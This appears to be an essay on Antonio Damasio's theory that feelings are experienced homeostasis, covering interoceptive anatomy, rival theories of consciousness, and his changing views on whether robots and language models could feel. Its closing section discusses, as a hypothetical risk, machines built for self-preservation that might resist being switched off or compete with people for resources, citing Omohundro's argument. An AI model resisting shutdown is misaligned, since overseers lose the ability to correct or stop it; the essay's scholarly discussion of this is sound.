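In ephaptic coupling, the electric field around active nerve fibres changes the firing of neighbouring fibres. Researchers have demonstrated it elsewhere in the nervous system. Singer and Damasio call it "plausible" for interoception and say that further research must confirm it. One experiment they cite found ephaptic coupling in the cerebellum, which people can lose without losing consciousness. It therefore cannot be sufficient for feeling, even if it occurs in the vagus nerve.

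The last feature is that small regions called circumventricular organs lack the blood–brain barrier, the tightly joined cells that line the brain's blood vessels and keep most substances in the blood away from neurons. One of these organs, the area postrema, detects toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting. Another, the subfornical organ, detects salt levels and signals the hypothalamus to adjust the kidneys.

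The anatomy here is well established, but it is a conjecture that it accounts for feeling because nervous and bodily processes "comingle" (Singer and Damasio's word) instead of one representing the other. Some comparisons count against using a lack of myelin to distinguish feelings from the senses that perceive the outside world. The fibres of the olfactory nerve have no myelin, yet smell is one of those senses. Insects have no true myelin in any of their nerves, so its absence cannot distinguish a bumblebee's feelings from its sight.

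### From an infected gut to feeling ill

A gut infection shows how these parts could work together. Bacteria damage the gut wall, and immune cells there release chemicals that cause inflammation. Receptors on vagal fibres respond to the inflammation and to stretching of the bowel. If Singer and Damasio are right, the surrounding chemicals also affect the exposed fibres along their length. The signals enter the brainstem at the nucleus tractus solitarius, which holds a map of the organs. Meanwhile, toxins in the blood reach the area postrema, which connects with the same nucleus.

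The brainstem and hypothalamus respond with nausea, vomiting and fever. Other signals go to the insula, which maps the organs again. The person feels ill, lies down and stops eating. Singer and Damasio stress that the feeling is diffuse, lasts until the infection clears, and grows with the severity of the disturbance. A continuous chemical signal would explain those qualities better than a brief alarm.

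Researchers can measure inflammation, nerve activity and fever without knowing whether the patient feels anything. Under general anaesthesia, a surgeon who pulls on the lining of the abdomen can slow the patient's heart through a vagal reflex, though the patient feels nothing. The nerve and its chemical surroundings are still there, so feeling must also depend on what the brain does with the signals. Damasio would look for this further step in the upper brainstem, for reasons he drew from stroke patients. Singer and Damasio do not identify what turns a map of the organs into a feeling.

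### Whether a useful feeling must be conscious

Singer and Damasio also argue that evolution would have favoured animals whose feelings were conscious. Hunger is useful because it makes an animal look for food, and they reason that it could not guide the animal's behaviour if the animal did not know it was hungry.

Much of the body's regulation works without any such knowledge, however, including the control of salt by the subfornical organ and the kidneys. The control of blood pressure is an even closer comparison. When someone stands up, blood collects in the legs and the pressure in the arteries drops. Stretch receptors in the artery walls then send fewer signals to the nucleus tractus solitarius, and the brainstem speeds up the heart and narrows the blood vessels within seconds. Some of these signals travel in unmyelinated vagal fibres and reach the same nucleus as the signals behind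 nausea, yet the person usually feels nothing.

Damasio's best answer is that reflexes suffice when the body can correct a problem internally with a fixed response. No reflex can find water, so a thirsty animal has to search, remember where it last drank and decide whether to risk meeting a lion at the waterhole. Damasio and Damasio describe this as life regulated "by choice and deliberation", and the division fits many cases. People feel thirst, cold and breathlessness, which they can act on, but not the salt content of their urine.

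But this shows only that information about the body must be able to influence many kinds of behaviour, not that the information must be felt. Damasio's 1994 account allows an unfelt somatic marker to guide a choice between two business partners, so an unfelt signal could presumably guide a choice between two waterholes. The argument explains why evolution would keep feelings once they existed, but not why the guidance involves experience.

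### The hard problem

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem of consciousness" to the question of why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience. In *Feeling and Knowing*, Damasio replies that this is "the wrong question", because nothing suggests that the brain alone generates consciousness. He argues that the rest of the body contributes through feeling, so any theory confined to the nervous system is likely to fail.

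The correction may matter for research, because if Damasio is right, neuroscientists who study only the cortex will miss part of what causes feelings. But Chalmers can ask the same question about the brain and the body together. Inflamed tissue, exposed axons and chemicals in the blood are physical, just as neurons are, and it is no more obvious why their interaction should feel like anything. Damasio's own "as-if body loop" also suggests that the brain can sometimes produce a feeling without the corresponding change in the body.

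Damasio gives a subtler reply in *The Strange Order of Things*. When someone sees a tree, the perceiver and the object are separate. In feeling, he writes, that division breaks down, and body and nervous system form a unity: "*Feeling is the mental aspect of that unity*." On this view, the bodily process and the feeling are the physical and mental sides of one process, so the first does not produce the second as a further effect. Lundh's example is that to feel tired is to be tired.

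That may be right, but a feeling doesn't always match the body's condition. Drinking relieves thirst within a minute or so, well before the water has restored the blood's normal concentration. And if some bodily processes have a mental side, Damasio still has to explain why the control of blood pressure ordinarily has none.

The Damasios are more modest in a later essay, *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*. They accept that the hard problem concerns how a physical thing can have experiences, and offer their account as a candidate mechanism. "Time will tell if our solution is correct," they write. So far they have proposed which processes accompany feeling and what feelings are for. Their proposal may well explain why pain is unpleasant and seems to belong to one body, though not why there is any experience at all.

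### LeDoux and the other theories

Joseph LeDoux accepts much of the same biology without placing feelings in it. In *The Four Realms of Existence* (2023), he describes loops that connect the organs with the brainstem, hypothalamus and limbic forebrain. In a review of the book, titled *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, Lundh (2026) observes that Damasio describes similar loops and says they produce hunger and thirst, whereas LeDoux mentions no feelings at that level. LeDoux writes that the body is "embrained", meaning that it influences the mind only through the brain's representation of it.

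He thinks experience requires a further step, in which the brain represents its own lower-level states again in working memory. The prefrontal cortex plays a large part in this step. Fear, for instance, requires someone to use the concept of fear to interpret a situation as dangerous to them. A person or animal without that concept could be aroused but not afraid.

The disagreement is largely about what counts as evidence. LeDoux regards verbal report as the best guide to consciousness, which makes him cautious about attributing it to animals. Lundh objects that when someone says "I am not angry" in an angry voice, most listeners trust the voice. That is a good reason to take expressions seriously, but it helps Damasio less than it seems to, because he classes such expressions as emotions that can occur without feeling. LeDoux's account also has a gap, since he concedes that working memory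 and mental models are not sufficient for experience and suggests that mammals may have vague feelings without concepts.

LeDoux holds a version of higher-order theory, according to which a mental state is conscious when the brain represents that state. Singer and Damasio contrast their account with this theory and two others. In global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with how far a system's parts form a unified whole. Singer and Damasio think that these theories help explain the richness of human experience, but that even a highly integrated system needs "a unifying representational anchor" in homeostatic feelings. Damasio had argued in 2021 that integrating more information enlarges a mind but does not give it an owner.

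The books offer no experiment to decide between Damasio's theory and the workspace theory. The workspace theory has an advantage in that it can explain why people feel hunger but don't feel their blood pressure being controlled, if the brain broadcasts information about hunger and handles blood pressure in a local circuit. Damasio can reply that hunger requires a choice and blood pressure control does not, but he would still have to identify what the brain does differently with the two signals.

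## Whether computers and language models could feel: Damasio's views from 2018 to 2026

Damasio has consistently argued since 2018 that a computer will not acquire feelings by becoming more intelligent, because feelings are experienced homeostasis. He has been less consistent about what a machine would need, sometimes requiring a living body and sometimes only a body that can be harmed. He also co-wrote two papers on machines with a form of homeostasis, one proposing a new class of robots and the other reporting a small working network.

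### Algorithms and organisms

In *The Strange Order of Things* (2018), Damasio argues against the view that living things are algorithms. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure whose result does not depend on what carries it out. Long division, for example, gives the same answer on paper and on a computer. Some people think minds are also substrate independent, meaning that a mind depends on how its processes are organised and not on the material that carries them out. If they are right, a suitable program could feel on any computer powerful enough to run it.

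In a 2018 interview that USC republished, *Human intelligence can't be transferred to machines*, Damasio said that minds "operate in two registers". The first covers perception, movement, memory, reasoning and language. It has to be precise, and he thought AI and robotics captured it well. The second covers emotions and feelings, which describe the state of life in the body, and he said AI and robotics did not address it. In a HuffPost essay, he allowed that artificial organisms could surpass human intelligence, but saw "no evidence to date" that they could generate feelings without "an actual living substrate". He added that the opposite hypothesis, that some designs might simulate feelings, was well worth investigating.

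The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because nobody has a test that would detect feelings in a machine. The positive claim is more interesting. *The messy biological basis of culture*, a review of the book, points out that if Damasio is right, the precise nature of the material determines whether something can have a mind. Even altering living things, for instance with artificial amino acids, might then have unforeseen consequences.

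### Soft robots that could come to harm

The next year Damasio helped to investigate the opposite hypothesis. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that an intelligent agent should have a goal of its own, self-preservation, which would give it a reason to care about the results of its actions. A chess program, by contrast, pursues its programmers' goal of winning, and nothing happens to the program if it loses.

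They looked to soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials. A rigid metal arm gives its controller little information about its own condition until something breaks, but sensors in a soft skin can detect when it stretches, heats up or tears a little. The paper cites materials such as an electronic skin that detects and locates damage, and soft circuits that repair themselves. A robot made this way would have a bodily condition that varies by degree, and it could learn which objects and actions improve or worsen that condition.

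Man and Damasio predicted that such machines would work well in a wider range of environments and "exhibit equivalents to feeling". That phrase could mean a control signal that functions like pain, or pain that the machine feels. They seem to have meant felt experience, since the blog SelfAwarePatterns quotes their complaint that engineers do not design today's robots to represent their internal state in a way that would let the robots "experience that state in a mental space".

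The design would provide the control signal, but whether it would also provide the experience is much less clear. A robot that detects a tear in its skin and pulls away has something close to what Damasio calls an emotion, and he holds that emotions can occur without any feeling.

### Two answers in 2021

In April 2021 Damasio gave a lecture on AI for a Moscow conference. HSE University's *What Can Make Robots More Human-like?* reports that he recommended making soft robots responsive to their own operational state and giving them interoception. It also acknowledges that no one has fully explained how processes in the body become mental experiences.

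*Feeling and Knowing*, published later that year, is much less encouraging to engineers. In passages that Lundh quotes, Damasio calls substrate independence a "bizarre consequence" of the success of computer science. He argues that a conscious mind is fundamentally the experience of a particular kind of organism in a particular state, so a mind without the organism would lack its foundation. According to a review of the book in Undark (2021), he says that people who hope to upload their minds to a computer would be reading a recipe instead of eating the meal.

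According to the review, he also thought that the lack of a body limits how intelligent and creative AI can become. His theory of feeling does not depend on this claim, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that artificial organisms can surpass human intelligence.

Damasio gave a different impression when he spoke to Science News for *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, where he did not mention living tissue. He said robots would need "a bit of vulnerability" to be conscious. If someone gave a computer something "homeostatic and regulatory" that let it sense deviations, he said, "you would be on the way to creating feelings for the computer".

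The two positions are compatible if the book is read narrowly. Damasio could hold that feelings need a material with certain properties, and that living tissue is the only one known to have them, though others might exist. The passage in the book is also about "our conscious minds", so it does not rule out other kinds of conscious mind.

But the condition he gave Science News is too easy to meet. A laptop already detects when its processor is too hot and slows it down. Bacteria regulate themselves far more thoroughly than a laptop, yet Damasio says they have no feelings because they form no images of their own state. By that standard, a computer would need a map of its own condition as well as a way to correct it. He also thinks that in animals the map and the body mix physically, and he did not tell Science News whether a computer would need that too. A computer that is "on the way" to feeling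 may therefore still lack most of what he thinks feeling requires.

### A network that regulates its own learning

Man, Damasio and Neven built an early software demonstration in *Need is All You Need* (2022). Hartmut Neven works at Google, which helped to fund the research. The system is a small neural network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and regulates its own learning rate, which determines how much it changes its connections after each example. The network adapts slowly if the rate is too low, and each new example disrupts what it has already learned if the rate is too high.

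Digits from 0 to 4 lower the learning rate of the network that processes them, and digits from 5 to 9 raise it, much as beer slows a person down and coffee speeds them up. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network can accept or reject the effect of the current digit.

Suppose the learning rate is at its starting value of 0.005 and the network reads the current image as a 7. Accepting the digit would raise the rate by one step of 0.0005, to 0.0055. To decide whether to accept it, the network tests two simulated versions of itself on the last 100 images, which it keeps in memory with their labels. One version learns from these images at 0.0055 and the other at 0.005. If the first classifies more of them correctly, the network accepts the digit and the rate rises to 0.0055. Otherwise the rate stays at 0.005. If the network had read the image as a 2, it would have compared 0.0045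 with 0.005.

Man and colleagues then made the environment unstable by swapping labels. After one swap, images of 0 might carry the label "nine" and images of 9 "zero", so the network had to unlearn the old labels. They compared the self-regulating network with one whose rate stayed fixed and one whose rate drifted at random, running each 20 times.

With no swaps, the fixed network was the most accurate, slightly ahead of the self-regulating one. The gap stayed small up to about 10 swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500 swaps per epoch, or one every 100 images, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to chance, which is 10 per cent for ten digits. The self-regulating network was far more accurate and kept improving. The random-rate network's results varied widely from run to run, so simply varying the rate was not a reliable solution.

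The same pattern appeared with pictures of clothing, but both image sets are simple, and the networks saw the same images in every epoch. Man and colleagues did not compare their method with Adam, a standard optimiser that automatically adjusts the size of each change. They argue that such optimisers rely on past changes that become misleading when the labels shift. That may be true, but only a comparison would show how much it matters. A network with a higher fixed rate would also have been a tougher comparison, because the self-regulating network did well under rapid change by raising its own rate.

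The network's regulation was also incomplete. When calm and unstable periods alternated, it raised its rate quickly in the unstable periods but hardly lowered it afterwards, which may explain its relatively poor accuracy in later calm periods.

The paper describes the network as vulnerable because misreading a digit could lead it to mispredict the digit's effect. In the published pseudocode, the network is less vulnerable, because the effect depends on the label it chooses, whether or not that label is correct. If it mistakes a 2 for a 7, the learning rate rises exactly as it would for a real 7, and the network has already tested that change. By contrast, seawater dehydrates a thirsty sailor even if he mistakes it for fresh water. In practice, the procedure is close to tuning a learning rate by trial and error.

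Man and colleagues do not claim that the network feels anything. It regulates one number and has no map of a body, so it shows only adaptation. It matters to Damasio's theory mainly because the regulated quantity affects the network's own ability to learn. Man and colleagues argue that designers of earlier "homeostatic" software had simply programmed the system to keep some arbitrary value within a range.

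### Digital machines and analogue feelings

By 2025 Damasio had a more specific reason to doubt that computers feel. Singer and Damasio argue that artificial neural networks resemble the fast, digital-like signalling behind perception and language, but handle the slow, graded signals of interoception poorly. They concede that digital systems can sometimes behave in an analogue-like way through complex and often resource-intensive computation, but say this "falls short" of the brain.

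A functionalist, who defines a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of, can reply with good reason that digital recordings reproduce the continuous sound of a violin so well that most listeners cannot hear the steps, and that engineers can make the steps finer if necessary. Nerve signals are noisy, so beyond a certain precision the extra detail would make no difference to the body. On this view, the amount of computation needed is a practical problem and has no bearing on whether the result could feel.

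Singer and Damasio themselves give examples that support functionalism. They praise neuromorphic hardware, which imitates biological processes, and in particular memristive components, whose response to a signal depends on earlier ones. These components are analogue but not alive. If feeling required only analogue signals, engineers might be able to supply them without living tissue.

Damasio's comparison with the recipe is a stronger reply because it does not depend on how precise the simulation is. A simulation of digestion digests no food, however detailed it is. Functionalists answer that some simulations do produce the real thing, since a computer that simulates a person doing arithmetic really does arithmetic. The two sides then disagree about whether feeling is more like digestion or arithmetic. Under Damasio's theory, it is more like digestion.

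Even so, the comparison is a much stronger objection to uploaded minds than to robots. An automatic insulin pump measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and adjusts the dose with a digital processor. The sugar and the insulin are real, so the pump isn't simulating homeostasis. A robot could regulate a real battery and a real skin in the same way, and that wouldn't be a simulation either.

### Language models and robots in 2026

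In his 2026 book, as quoted by Cooperman, Damasio writes that language models such as ChatGPT "have no body, and so no possibility of such feelings". He writes that artificial minds do not need to worry about their lives because they are not alive, and so "they have nothing to lose".

This follows from his theory. The computers that run a language model need power and cooling, but the model has no bodily condition of its own to keep within limits, and if one computer fails, another can run an identical copy. A model's statements about hunger or fear would not change his mind either. In the 2021 lecture, he pointed out that actors convince an audience of feelings they do not have. A chatbot trained on human writing can likewise write what a hungry person would write without being hungry.

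Damasio is more open about other machines. Cooperman also quotes him conceding that "we can't rule out the possibility" of something that gives a machine a sense of itself, though it would not have a consciousness like ours. In *Why Consciousness Needs a Body*, the notes to a podcast interview, Shermer (2026) reports that Damasio leaves room for a fundamentally different machine consciousness. When Nautilus asked whether a body could make AI vulnerable enough to be conscious, Damasio began his answer with "Yes, it could develop consciousness".

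He then explained why a robot's vulnerability differs from a person's. Someone can disconnect a robot or destroy it with an axe, but its switches "are always going to work the same way", while a human body is born, grows, lives as an adult, declines and dies. When the interviewer asked whether engineers could program a robot to decay, Damasio said they could, but that "nobody knows enough about robots".

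Taken literally, the contrast is too sharp, because a machine's batteries lose capacity and its joints wear out. It is also unclear why a feeling now should depend on a death decades away. A person who stopped ageing would presumably still feel thirsty on a hot day.

Damasio has a better point about the difference between stopping and dying. Someone can switch a robot off for a year and restart it with nothing lost, but a person without oxygen for that long cannot be revived. An animal must keep regulating itself to survive, while most machines can pause. This would be a reason to think ordinary robots have little at stake. The argument would not rule out feeling in a machine whose memory and materials broke down permanently whenever its regulation failed, which engineers could in principle build.

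By 2026, Damasio requires a living body for a consciousness like ours, but not for every possible consciousness. He also writes in the 2026 book, "We must be able to feel in order to become conscious," and he doesn't seem to have spelled out what his concession means for this claim. If the claim applies to machines too, a conscious machine would have to feel in some way, and feeling would not require living tissue. If a machine could be conscious without feeling, then feelings are the foundation of consciousness only in animals. He could avoid this choice by ruling out conscious machines, but he has declined to do so.

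The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a related view in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), arguing that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He also thinks it is a bad idea to create conscious AI, or AI that merely seems conscious, whereas Damasio has helped propose machines that might have something like feelings.

### The danger of machines that protect themselves

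Both machine papers raise a worry about their own proposal. Man and colleagues ask, "Robots optimized for self-preservation — what could possibly go wrong?" A machine that puts its own survival first might resist people who try to switch it off, or compete with them for resources.

In the 2019 paper, Man and Damasio propose empathy as the remedy. They suggest that a robot with feelings would not be dangerous if it could also know about the feelings of others. They reduce this to two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. The 2022 paper repeats the idea in a sentence, then discusses a more immediate risk. Recommender systems that adapt quickly to changes in mood and taste could make money for companies while leaving people feeling unable to escape the algorithm.

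Knowing what others feel is a weak safeguard, since a swindler may understand his victims' feelings very well. Damasio's patient Elliot could solve social problems on paper but still behaved badly in life, which Damasio attributed to a lack of emotion rather than knowledge. Damasio told Nautilus in 2026 that a person can understand what someone else needs and still not care. The robot would therefore have to be moved by other people's distress, strongly enough to accept harm to itself. The two rules don't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

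But leaving feelings out would not remove the danger. Man and Damasio cite a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, since it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off. A machine could therefore resist shutdown without feeling anything. The homeostatic design makes self-preservation the machine's basic goal instead of a means to some other end.

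SelfAwarePatterns also objects that engineers might create "a race of slaves", machines with an interest in their own survival that people force to work. How serious this is depends on what "equivalents to feeling" means. If these equivalents are only control signals, a damaged robot is no worse off than a damaged car, but if they are experiences, giving a robot the vulnerability Damasio recommends also makes it able to suffer.
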